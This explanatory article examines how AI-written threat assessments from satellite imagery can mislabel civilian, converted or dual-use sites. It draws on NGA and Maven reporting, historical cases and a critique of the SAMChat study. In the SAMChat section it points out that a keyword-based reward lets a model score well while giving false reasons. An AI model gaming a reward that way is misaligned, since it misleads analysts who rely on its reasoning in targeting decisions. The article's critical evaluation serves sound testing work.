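# How AI-written threat assessments from satellite imagery go wrong, and how to check them

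## What an automated imagery report is and who uses one

An automated imagery report is an account of a place that software writes from satellite images, with little or no human drafting. The fullest reports contain a name for the site, a list of what stands there, an opinion on how dangerous it is, and advice on whether to keep watching it. Intelligence agencies have wanted computers to help with overhead photographs since the Cold War, but software that also writes up the findings is much newer.

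The work belongs to geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), the practice of drawing conclusions from images, maps and other data tied to a location. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is in charge of it. Anyone judging one of these reports needs to separate the description of what the image shows from the threat assessment, which covers the danger the site poses. A threat assessment always goes beyond the image, because a camera records roofs, fences and vehicles but not what the people inside intend to do.

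### From image to decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a fenced compound with six round concrete pads, a low building in the middle and four long vehicles. The picture goes through five more steps before anyone acts on it, and each step adds something the camera did not capture.

Resolution and revisit time limit what satellite images can show before any software analyses them. Resolution is the width of the ground covered by one pixel. At 30 centimetres, about the sharpest that companies commonly sell, a long lorry is thirty or forty pixels long and has a clear outline; at ten metres, it takes up only one or two pixels. Revisit time is the time between chances to photograph the same place. It can be under an hour or many days, depending on how many satellites the operator has, and cloud can make it longer. Each image therefore shows a place at only one moment. Brett Markham, NGA's deputy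 director, said in May 2026 that some people believe the agency can already watch everything all the time, but added, "I wish that were true," according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

The next step is computer vision, software that finds and names objects in a picture. It draws a box around each long vehicle and labels it "launcher" or "lorry", usually with a confidence score, a number for how strongly the output favours that label. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, notes that an analyst can often make do with "tank" or "truck", but targeting may require telling one model of Russian tank from another. Pierson adds that the labelled training pictures for this are hard to get and go out of date as armies modify their equipment. Pierson also finds little doctrine on how finished intelligence should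 reflect a machine's confidence and errors, so the person who reads the report may never see the score.

"Four launchers, six pads" is a list of objects. The site label, "surface-to-air missile site", is a claim about site function, meaning what people use the place for now, and it needs a rule that connects appearance with purpose. A ring of pads is a signature, a visible pattern that analysts take as a sign of a certain kind of site. Signatures are unreliable for look-alikes, which are civilian sites with the same pattern, and for converted sites, which are former military sites that people now use for something else or preserve for their history. If the compound closed decades ago and is now a museum with old launchers on the pads, the label is wrong even though every detection is correct. SpaceNews describes algorithms as more limited than human analysts in handling this kind of context.

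In some systems, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can then write the report's prose. Developers train it on huge numbers of pictures paired with words. It writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation given the picture, the question and the answer so far. Its paragraphs are equally fluent whether a user asks for a description or a threat assessment. For the compound, it might write "active air-defence site, high threat to aircraft in the area", even though the image doesn't directly show that the site is active or that the threat is high.

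In other systems, the model that writes the report never receives the image. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank to the Pentagon's main targeting software, cites a former NGA technology chief who says Maven's language models take in thousands of detections from separate computer-vision models and look for patterns over time. Any errors in those detections carry over to the language model, which cannot check them against the imagery unless someone connects it.

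In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) judge that language models are suited to writing reports. They questioned Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo. It summarised a mission report well, but when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so this result is only a reason to test a current system for consistency.

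A recommendation also involves a judgment about priorities, because satellite time used to watch one site can't be used for another. Some systems act on recommendations directly. In a tip-and-cue system, a detection by one sensor automatically triggers a closer look by another. Pierson shows such a system continuously watching a container ship after signs of possibly suspicious activity. The Pentagon's software can also make recommendations about weapons. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the forces available for a strike, which the user can compare by time, distance and fuel.

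The last step is the decision, which a person has the authority to make and is responsible for. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in March 2026 and described the first step as "left click, right click, left click", after which the detection enters a workflow that can end in a strike. A former senior defence official complained to the same outlet that viewers wrongly concluded AI was running the war. But some commanders want decisions made very quickly. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Whitworth, speaking as NGA's director, said Army leaders hope for units that can make a thousand decisions an hour on choosing and dismissing targets. A unit that made them one at a time would have 3.6 seconds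 for each, which leaves little time for thought.

### Who produces these reports

Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that the agency's analysts start by running computer vision on an image. He said this helps show which images deserve a look, and the analysts then work out what they mean. Dille, who reported the remarks for the news site MeriTalk, adds that the analysts' observations go back into the AI systems in structured form. Any mistakes in those observations presumably go back in too. The agency gets millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth, and has begun to train the best industry models on its own past reporting. A model trained this way may well learn to write in the style of a finished assessment even when the evidence is weak.

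Some products reach their readers without going through an analyst. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA now marks these with a border that includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that Whitworth's intended readers include combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president, who can then ask further questions. A grid in the border shows whether a machine did the exploitation (extracting information from the image) or the dissemination. This seems to conflict with Whitworth's description of the products as "100 percent machine-generated", and a careful reader should rely on the grid. NGA would not release a picture of the border or its full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether these products only list detections or also assess threats. Whitworth, as quoted, gave no error rate for them but did say that a human may need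 to double-check those used for targeting, warning and navigation safety.

The agency's new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, announced in May 2026 a coming "blueprint" for an "AI first organization" in which humans stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", a phrase that doesn't specify which decisions those are. She added that asking what an image means remains human work, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). By June, every new recruit had to show some skill with AI and all existing staff had to take training in it, according to Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). The article also reports an NGA official's fear that employees will depend on AI so much that their own skills deteriorate.

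Accounts differ on how far automation has gone. *GEOINT Symposium 2026 Wrap Up* (2026), from the field's trade body, USGIF, describes a shift from experiment to everyday operation. Pierson, with information current to January 2026, writes that analysts still do most of the scanning and identifying by hand. Pierson wants machine-first detection to be the default and so has reason to stress delay, just as a trade body has reason to stress progress. Both are probably describing the same offices, where detection software is widely used but people still check and interpret much of what it finds.

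Maven is the Pentagon's AI programme for analysing imagery and other data. It began in 2017 as a way to get through drone video that nobody had time to watch. The name now covers several things, the most relevant here being Maven Smart System, a map-based program from Palantir that combines many data feeds and lets a user go from a detection to a strike. NGA has supplied the computer vision for imagery. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command already used the system. CSIS credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the war in which a strike hit a school in Minab. In March, a Pentagon memo ordered the system's administration moved from NGA to the office of the chief digital and AI officer by the end of September. The language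 model that writes the text can also change. The system had relied on Anthropic's Claude, but by the time CSIS published its guide, the Pentagon had told its suppliers to remove Claude from their defence work.

Companies also produce such analysis, and governments buy it. Under a programme called Luno, NGA pays vendors for AI-enabled products based on satellite imagery, according to SpaceNews' *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*. The agency's head of commercial operations put the share of Luno contracts that use some form of AI at 85 to 90 per cent and was "shocked" by it, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. In China, the Hangzhou company MizarVision runs AI over Chinese and Western satellite images and has published details of military movements.

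### Why agencies automate

The plainest reason to automate these reports is that there are too many images for people to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts, more than twice NGA's entire workforce, which Nextgov puts at about 14,500. NGA's director told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026) that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

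The other reason is that missing something can have serious consequences. Pierson gives the example of October 1962, when photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba, giving President Kennedy thirteen days to act. An agency that leaves most of its pictures unopened can't know what is in them, and NGA argues for generative AI on the grounds that critical intelligence could be missed simply because people cannot process it all. Fatigue also causes misses. Stanley recalled that Maven started partly because staff who stared at screens for 16 hours missed things.

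There is a strong case for using software to search satellite images, since most would otherwise probably go unexamined. Once the search has cut thousands of images down to a few dozen, a person may well have time to examine them, so the case for letting software write the threat assessment is weaker.

### Counting the errors

Whether software searches well is a matter of counting. Say it examines 1,000 sites, and someone later establishes what each one really is. These counts are invented:

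| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really military | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really civilian | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The 90 civilian sites that the software flagged are false alarms. Recall is the share of military sites that it flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of civilian sites that it did not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged sites that are military, 80 out of 170, or 47 per cent. The base rate is the share of all sites that are military, here 10 per cent.

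Precision is the most useful figure for somebody holding a report on one flagged site. In this example, it means the site is slightly more likely to be civilian than military. Sellers tend to advertise accuracy instead, which is the share of all 1,000 sites that the software classified correctly. The software's accuracy here is 89 per cent, while a program that flagged no sites would score 90 per cent.

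An operator can usually reduce misses by lowering the confidence score at which the software raises a flag, but this also produces more false alarms. An agency that worries most about misses would naturally choose a lower score.

Most public claims for Maven are about speed and staffing. CSIS cites exercises in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and then that the best way to measure a year's work is "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their output. Speed is useful, but it isn't one of the quantities in the table. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* does list among Maven's benefits models whose accuracy is improving to "meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no recall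 or precision figure.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

People in this field call the software "dual use" because it has both military and civilian uses. NGA, which runs computer vision for targeting, also helps firefighters. Whitworth counted more than 600 requests for mapping support on 82 wildfires in 19 states, as well as help for rescue teams after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. In March 2026 NGA asked industry for a system that extracts buildings, roads and other features from imagery, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026). A building outline is as useful to a crew counting damaged homes as to an officer planning a strike. But a false alarm after a hurricane may waste a crew's afternoon, while one in targeting may kill whoever is in the building, so a good record in disaster relief is weak evidence that the software is fit for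 choosing targets.

A site can also be dual-use, meaning it serves civilian and military purposes at once. Examples are an airport that handles both passengers and air force transports, or a power station that supplies a hospital and a barracks. The label "military" is partly correct for these sites, whereas it is wrong for look-alikes and converted sites. The table above has no row for dual-use sites, and software that must choose between "military" and "civilian" will misdescribe them either way. A sharper image may not help, because a runway looks the same whoever is using it.

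## What a satellite image can show about how a site is used

A satellite image shows the physical form of a site, but the site's function depends on who uses it and for what. Geographers distinguish land cover, the material on the ground such as concrete, grass or water, from land use, which is what people do there. According to *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025), simple observation can establish land cover, but establishing land use requires some analysis of local social and economic activity. For example, a school and a barracks may have the same land cover if both consist of long concrete buildings around a yard.

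*Comparison of two data fusion approaches for land use classification* (2023) explains that traditional methods of classifying images struggle with land use because the colours and textures in an image closely follow land cover. The French national mapping agency keeps separate lists for land cover and land use, and its list of uses has a category for areas that are under construction, abandoned, unused or of unknown use. Threat assessments could benefit from a similar category. *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that analyse cities, takes building functions from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, rather than from imagery. If the map has no label for a building, the benchmark leaves it unlabelled. Its named categories include housing, education, industry and religion, but not military buildings.

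Photographs from the ground can add a good deal because they show details that mostly can't be seen from above. *Urban land-use analysis using proximate sensing imagery* (2021) surveys research that used side views, signs and decorations to decide what buildings are for, and reports some promise in photographs of interiors.

### Cues and their civilian explanations

Analysts who have only the overhead view infer from visual cues how a site is used. Each cue below gives some evidence but also has ordinary civilian explanations.

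| Cue | Possible military reading | Civilian arrangements that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: repeated pads, or small buildings set apart behind earth banks | Missile battery, ammunition store | Fuel tanks, sewage works, explosives stores at quarries, fireworks factories |
| Fences and guard posts | Base, weapons plant | Airports, prisons, waterworks, power stations, schools |
| Rows of long or identical vehicles | Launchers, a convoy | Haulage yards, timber lorries, mobile cranes, bus depots |
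| Traffic over time: sudden arrivals, work at night | Deployment, delivery of weapons | Shift changes, harvests, school terms, building work |
| Links to other sites: a road, a pipeline, a shared builder | Part of a known weapons programme | Ordinary utilities, state contractors that build dams as well as barracks |

The strength of a cue depends on how much more often it occurs at military sites than at civilian ones. If nine in ten bases have a double fence and so do three in ten factories, seeing one triples the odds that a site is a base rather than a factory. That is useful evidence but far from proof. Cues also tend to occur together. A site with guards will usually have a fence and a single gate as well, so an assessment that lists all three as separate reasons offers little more evidence than one that lists only the guards.

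Traffic is often the best cue because it reflects how a site is used now, rather than what its buildings were designed for. But it takes many images to establish a pattern, and people can misinterpret the vehicles they see, as US analysts did with trucks at Iraqi sites in 2002.

### Look-alikes and the mill at Al-Hasakah

In 2009 several websites published aerial photographs of a remote building in Myanmar and speculated that it was a nuclear reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had already investigated the building and confirmed that it was a machine shop, according to *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (Hibbs, 2011). Such questions are easy to settle when someone can visit the site, but one about a cotton-spinning mill near Al-Hasakah, in north-eastern Syria, took longer.

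The suspicion began in 2006, when a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed that relatives of President Assad were running secret nuclear work at Al-Hasakah in Syria. Nobody has ever confirmed the claim. The next year Israel bombed a building elsewhere in Syria that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a reactor. Investigators also believed that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had another government customer they had not yet identified. They searched satellite imagery of the region and picked out the largest industrial complex in Al-Hasakah.

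Khan's network had supplied Libya with plans for a plant to house centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A former UN investigator said that the layout of the Syrian complex matched those plans almost exactly, with a large building and three smaller workshops, according to an Associated Press story carried by Lincoln Daily News (2011). The car parks were also similar, with a covered area to keep off the sun. Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011) notes that the plans showed even the position of the toilet-paper holders, but the investigator's public comparison covered only things visible from above.

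The Associated Press (2011) inferred from this resemblance that Syria may have been pursuing two routes to a bomb, since such a coincidence in design was unlikely. There was some other evidence, including letters between Khan and a Syrian official about scientific cooperation. But investigators had found no sign of nuclear production at the complex, and hardly anyone disputed that it now spun cotton. A commentary from the Washington Institute, a think tank, called it "the suspect building, now a textile plant". The allegation was now about what the builders had originally intended, so new images of cotton lorries at the gate could not refute it.

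When Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, opened the site to public discussion, the smaller cues proved ambiguous. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), Lewis pointed out a long, narrow shed nearby with vents along the roof ridge, which looked like a munitions store but could equally have been a warehouse. A reader then noticed that the site had no high-voltage power lines. This didn't help distinguish a spinning mill from a centrifuge plant, because both would need them. Lewis nevertheless wondered, in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), whether someone had buried the lines, which would have been a sign of concealment.

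Telephone calls settled the matter. The mill's website had photographs of its machines, some showing the makers' logos. Paul-Anton Krüger, a German journalist, rang the makers and found a representative whose company had installed machinery there in 2003, replacing older East German equipment. That led him to the East German firm's successor, whose chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, had been chief engineer on the site from 1981 until the handover in April 1984. Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) reports that Grobe described the purpose of each building before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles. The three "workshops" were warehouses for raw cotton, raw polyester and finished product, and they differed in size because the yarn was two-thirds cotton.

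Lewis then dated the mill using a Landsat image from May 1984. The image is so coarse that the mill is only a faint blue box, but he matched the river and roads to those in a modern image. By January 1984, when Khan made his first documented approach to a foreign customer, Grobe had been building for almost three years. Grobe's memory alone might not have been enough, but it agreed with the image, the machinery supplier and a Syrian news story about East German machines arriving in 1983. Lewis acknowledged that the resemblance might still not be a coincidence, since Libya's plans could have copied the mill. An inspection might have been less conclusive. Hibbs thought inspectors would be unlikely to find traces of enrichment even if it had taken place there, because the Syrians would have cleaned the building thoroughly.

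### Converted and historical sites

The military features visible at a converted site are real evidence of its past use. Missile batteries leave behind concrete pads, bunkers and a perimeter road, which are expensive to remove and may outlast the missiles by half a century. The land around them may now hold a park, a farm or, as at the former base in Minab, a school. Weapons even remain at some sites, such as the Cold War Nike battery just north of San Francisco, which the US National Park Service preserves with missiles on display.

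China once tested high explosives for nuclear weapons at Haiyan, which is now part of a national museum and has a model of a test device on the old firing pad. Albright and Faragasso (2026), in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, compare it with a suspected test site at Yongdok-dong in North Korea. Small craters appear from time to time on the pad at Yongdok-dong, and workers rebuilt several storage buildings there in late 2025. Changes like these between dated images are much better evidence of present military use than the shape of a bunker. Changes at a museum are more likely to be coaches in the car park and new footpaths.

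Aircraft are harder to judge because they look much the same whether or not they can fly. Tucson, Arizona, has a working air force base, a military storage yard with thousands of retired aircraft, and a large aviation museum side by side. Museum aircraft tend to be single examples of many types, and they rarely move. A storage yard has long rows of one type, often with covered engines or missing parts. Some yards hold only airliners, but the one at Tucson belongs to the air force, and some of its aircraft may fly again. An assessment could correctly call that yard military but would be wrong to report "several hundred operational fighters" there.

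Old forts, particularly star-shaped ones, are usually easier to recognise. Many are now parks or hotels, but armies still occupy some, so it is better to look up the present occupant than to assume from a fort's age that it has no garrison.

### Dual-use sites

At some dual-use sites, the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes. Calder Hall, a British reactor that opened in 1956, made electricity for homes and plutonium for weapons. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), who worked on North Korea as an analyst and manager at the CIA, considers the two purposes impossible to separate. Froscher discusses Calder Hall because North Korea based its reactor at Yongbyon on similar technology. A power line from Yongbyon to the grid would have shown that the reactor supplied electricity, but not that its plutonium was for peaceful purposes.

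The fuel in the type of reactor at Yongbyon corrodes in ordinary storage ponds, so whatever the motive, the operator has to reprocess it, which means chemically separating out the plutonium. A possible reprocessing plant there was therefore weaker evidence that North Korea wanted weapons than many people thought in the late 1980s. Froscher borrows a distinction from the intelligence scholar Greg Treverton between puzzles, which the right information would solve, and mysteries, which involve intentions and allow only a reasoned judgment. The reactor's purpose was a mystery in this sense, although its capacity was a puzzle.

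In the declassified record, US analysts left the purpose open for years, then began around the end of 1991 to describe a weapons programme as fact. Froscher finds no new technical evidence in that record to explain the change and suggests that broader beliefs about North Korea may have shifted. The suspicion was right, at least in the end, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Being cautious about what an ambiguous site is for therefore doesn't justify assuming that it is harmless.

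### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

After North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its work at Yongbyon, US intelligence looked for secret nuclear sites elsewhere. It already had a candidate in Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon, where satellite photographs from 1989 had shown tunnels and pipelines under construction, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The heaps of excavated soil were large enough to suggest a cavity that could hold a reactor. Dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system, and the military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* summarises South Korean reports that also described a 3,000-volt fence around an artificial lake.

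All of this was suggestive, but a hydroelectric scheme also needs dams, tunnels and electrical works, and a country with few construction crews might well use the same crew twice. In August 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that US intelligence analysts believed the site would be either a reactor or a reprocessing plant, but that national security officials had reached no conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Myohyang Mountains* records that early press reports placed the dig in the wrong mountains, north-east of Yongbyon. In South Korea an opposition lawmaker said that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year, citing the engineers, the wiring and a dam as proof.

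The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, identified the complex in 1998 as a copy of the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. Froscher thinks prior belief probably played a part, because the agency's director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Analysts who are sure a secret site exists are likely to find one. Other parts of the intelligence community were less convinced. Outside government, Quinones argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, drawing on extensive visits to the country, that it put all sorts of things underground and that the United States should inspect the site before judging it.

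North Korea first asked for $300 million for access and eventually accepted food aid, which Froscher puts at 400,000 tons and NTI at 600,000. In May 1999 a US team of fourteen spent three days at the site. They measured every underground area, filmed the tunnels and crossed them repeatedly by routes they chose. Almost all the tunnels were bare rock and showed no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official report reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999).

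However, the empty tunnels were not enough to clear the site. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported that State Department spokesman James Rubin said construction had not reached the stage at which one would expect to find relevant equipment. The measurements were more decisive. The inspectors' report concluded that the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and that the site was not well designed for reprocessing, though substantial modifications could change this. The US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reported that a second team found the same empty complex a year later.

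The inspections established what the tunnels did not contain, but the tunnels' purpose is still unclear. North Korea had initially said they were for storing food. Sharper images might not have helped. 38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* (2020) examined another tunnel complex in modern commercial imagery and concluded that such images give only "a very limited understanding" of what an underground site is for.

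The inspections also did not clear the surrounding hills. Asian officials told Albright and Faragasso's institute that North Korea had an explosives test site somewhere at Kumchang-ri. The institute searched Google Earth and found a candidate about a kilometre from the tunnels, with a bunker behind earth banks and what look like craters five to eight metres wide. Another group had labelled the same place a missile launch site. This search also started from the belief that there was something to find, but the craters are a kind of physical evidence that was never found at the tunnels. The institute calls the site only "probable".

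### Checking the image itself

Anyone interpreting a satellite image of a site assumes that it shows the right place at a known time. The relevant date is when the satellite took the image, which can be years before someone published it or put it in a report. Online maps also join images from different days, so two halves of one compound may be shown in different years. When the dates are known, two images can narrow down when a change happened. CSIS used satellite images from October 1984 and September 1987 to estimate that construction at Punggye-ri, North Korea's nuclear test site, began in 1985 or 1986.

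An object may be missing from a satellite image because it is too small for the image to show. The 1984 picture of Punggye-ri came from an American spy satellite that could resolve about a metre, while the French satellite used for 1987 had ten-metre pixels at best. Earthworks may show up in both, but smaller features can disappear in the French image. The craters at Yongdok-dong are 1.7 to 3 metres wide, which is roughly six to ten pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel but only a fraction of one pixel at ten metres. A finding of "no craters visible" in a ten-metre image is therefore not evidence that there are no craters.

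What an image shows also depends on the season and the day of the week. Summer leaves hide tracks and small buildings, while snow can show which roads people clear and which roofs are warm. A cotton mill may be surrounded by lorries after the harvest and quiet in spring. A school's yard is empty during the holidays, which can make it look like a disused barracks. A reader who finds "no civilian activity" in a report should therefore check which days the images were taken.

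The image may also be a fake. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the *Tehran Times*, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures, which it said showed a US radar in Qatar that Iran had completely destroyed. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers traced the pictures to a US base in Bahrain. DW, the German broadcaster, established that the "before" picture was a real Google Earth image from 10 February 2025 with a false caption. Someone had used AI to turn the same image into the "after" picture. A row of cars stood in identical positions in both pictures, which were supposedly taken before and after a devastating attack. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that the second picture contained buildings that were not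 in the first and an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools.

A vision-language model given that second picture might well write a fluent damage report about the wrong country. The picture was worthless as evidence, but exposing it as a fake did not show that the bases were unharmed. Other evidence was needed to tell whether they had been damaged. Al Jazeera had reported that two missiles struck the base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images published by Reuters showed damage to the one in Bahrain, including to the dome that appears in the doctored picture.

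Other fakes were caught in different ways. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared another picture of the supposedly wrecked Qatar radar with satellite images of the real one and found that they looked nothing alike. A fake image of aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground in Iran had gibberish for coordinates. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide from the mapping company Soar Atlas, recommends checking for a named satellite operator and being suspicious of detail finer than commercial satellites provide. These signs of fakery will probably become rarer as AI image tools improve, and the tools are already easy to get. In July 2026 Google paused a feature that produced AI satellite images after journalists and human rights advocates objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

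Detection software is only a partial answer. DW warns that it can flag genuine pictures as fake, and a fake made with another company's software may not carry Google's watermark. It is safer to trace the image to the operator's archive, confirm the coordinates and time, and compare it with a separate image of the same place. When pictures circulated of the civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the satellite company Vantor compared them with its own imagery, which helped confirm that they were fake.

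## How well AI models tell military sites from civilian ones

The obvious way to test how well a model recognises military sites is to show it pictures of military and civilian places and count the right answers. The score depends heavily on which places are pictured and how the question is worded. A study by two engineers at the Middle East Technical University in Ankara illustrates both effects and gives enough detail for an outsider to work out what its figures mean.

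### The SAMChat study

*MilChat* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) describes training a small vision-language model to recognise surface-to-air missile sites. A revised version, *SAMChat* (Köksal and Alatan, November 2025), renamed the model and the image collection but kept the main results of over 80 per cent recall and "98% precision".

For the military pictures, the researchers downloaded high-resolution images of missile sites around the world, using a list compiled by satellite-imagery enthusiasts. An expert in military aerial imagery checked whether each image showed a military area. The final set had 318 images of 129 sites. Some show the classic ring of launch pads, while others show installations that are small or partly hidden by the terrain. For the civilian pictures, the researchers picked cities at random from a public list and shifted the coordinates slightly, so that some images would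 show outskirts, farmland or empty ground.

They then had a much larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, describe each image in four to six sentences. The "72B" stands for 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The model they were training has 2 billion. If the large model's description of a missile site contained a word like "military", "missile" or "silo", they classed the image as easy, and otherwise as hard. The training set had 101 easy missile-site images and 200 civilian ones. The test set had 15 easy images, 188 hard ones from locations that were not in the training set, and 100 civilian ones. (This makes 304 missile-site images, 14 fewer than the researchers collected.)

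Training the final model took two stages. In the first, it learned from written examples of step-by-step reasoning. The large model wrote long descriptions of the training images, and GPT-4o turned them into reasoning that went from visible features, such as circular pads and a radar, to a conclusion. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers for each image and a program gave each answer a reward. The reward was higher if an answer about a missile site contained a military keyword, or if an answer about a civilian image contained none. Following the required format also raised the reward, regardless of the answer's content.

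This reward doesn't depend on whether the pads and radar in the model's reasoning exist. The researchers didn't check this in the test either, because they searched only the final answer for keywords. A model could score well while giving false reasons, which matters to anyone who treats its reasoning as evidence.

The researchers compared several versions of the model:

| Version | Missile-site images caught (of 203) | Civilian images flagged (of 100) |
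|---|---|---|
| Before any training on these images | 39 | 1 |
| After learning from short descriptions | 97 | 1 |
| After learning from reasoning examples | 148 | 4 |
| After keyword rewards only | 158 | 4 |
| After reasoning examples, then keyword rewards | 164 | 2 |

The final version caught 164 of 203 images, a recall of 81 per cent, including all 15 easy images and 149 of the 188 hard ones. A version trained with keyword rewards alone, and no written examples, did nearly as well. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning when to use the word "military" rather than learning to detect more in the images. False alarms barely rose, so the model wasn't simply using the word everywhere.

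General-purpose models did much worse on the same test. GPT-4o caught 32 per cent of the missile-site images, Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught 33 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 caught 13 per cent. Far stronger models have since replaced these three, which date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what a general model can do now. The study's more lasting result is that training a small model on about 300 images quadrupled its recall.

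### What the "98% precision" means

The final version of the model flagged 166 images, of which 164 showed missile sites, so its precision was 98.8 per cent. The figure Köksal and Alatan report as precision is actually specificity, the share of civilian images the model left unflagged (98 of 100). The error is easy to spot in their results for two older models, GeoChat and RS-LLaVA, which flagged no images. Precision is undefined in that case, but they report it as 100 per cent.

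Precision and specificity are close here only because two-thirds of the test images showed missile sites. In a wide search, where such sites are rare, precision can be far lower than specificity.

A hundred civilian images is also a small sample. If a model wrongly flags two of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. GPT-4o flagged none, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. When a test of *n* images produces no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. To show that a model wrongly flags fewer than one civilian site in a thousand, a tester would therefore need about 3,000 civilian images with no errors.

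More civilian images of the same sort would not help much. Random points around cities mostly show housing, roads and fields, and few show military look-alikes such as sewage works, fuel depots or explosives stores. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary civilian places and 30 per cent of look-alikes (invented rates). Its specificity would be about 98 per cent in a test with 98 ordinary places and two look-alikes, but about 84 per cent in a test with 50 of each. Someone reading a report on a flagged site needs the figure for look-alikes, because a civilian site that software has flagged probably looks more military than most.

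The landscape may have helped the model too. Köksal and Alatan say their missile sites were in "secluded areas", while the civilian images came from in and around cities. A model could classify some of the images correctly by telling remote country from suburbs. To rule this out, a tester would pair each missile site with a civilian site in similar country nearby, such as a quarry or a pumping station.

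The model's mistakes suggest that look-alikes are a weakness. Köksal and Alatan report that it could mistake industrial facilities and circular fields for military sites, and could miss real ones because of vegetation, camouflage or low resolution. They conclude that the model relies heavily on geometric cues, which are sometimes not enough. Pierson writes that negative examples, meaning images without the thing the model should find, often matter as much in training as positive ones. Negative examples matter at least as much when testing a model.

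The right answers in this test were also based on what was visible, not on what the site was used for. The expert judged whether an image showed a military area, so the study doesn't measure how well the model separates working batteries from abandoned ones. A preserved missile site with its pads intact might well count as a correct detection, but it would be a false alarm for somebody deciding whether the site is a threat today.

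Scoring by keyword can also produce false detections. A plain search for "military" would count "there are no military structures here" as a detection, and "silo" appears in descriptions of farms as well as missile bases. So few civilian images were flagged that this can't have raised the false-alarm count by much, but anyone reusing the method on farmland should read the answers as well.

The choice of hard images makes Köksal and Alatan's comparison of their small model with a large one misleading. They present the small model's much higher recall as evidence that specialised training beats size, but 188 of the 203 missile-site images were in the test because the large model had failed to use a military word for them. It could score only on the 15 easy ones, which gave it a recall of 7.4 per cent. On the full collection of 318 images, it used such a word for about a third. Other general-purpose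 models may also have scored lower because of this selection, since images that one model gets wrong are often hard for others.

The same choice makes the small model's result more impressive. It caught 81 per cent of a set that consisted mostly of difficult images, and would probably have caught more on a more typical mix of missile sites. The study is good evidence that specialised training improves recall, but not that such a model is safe to use on look-alikes.

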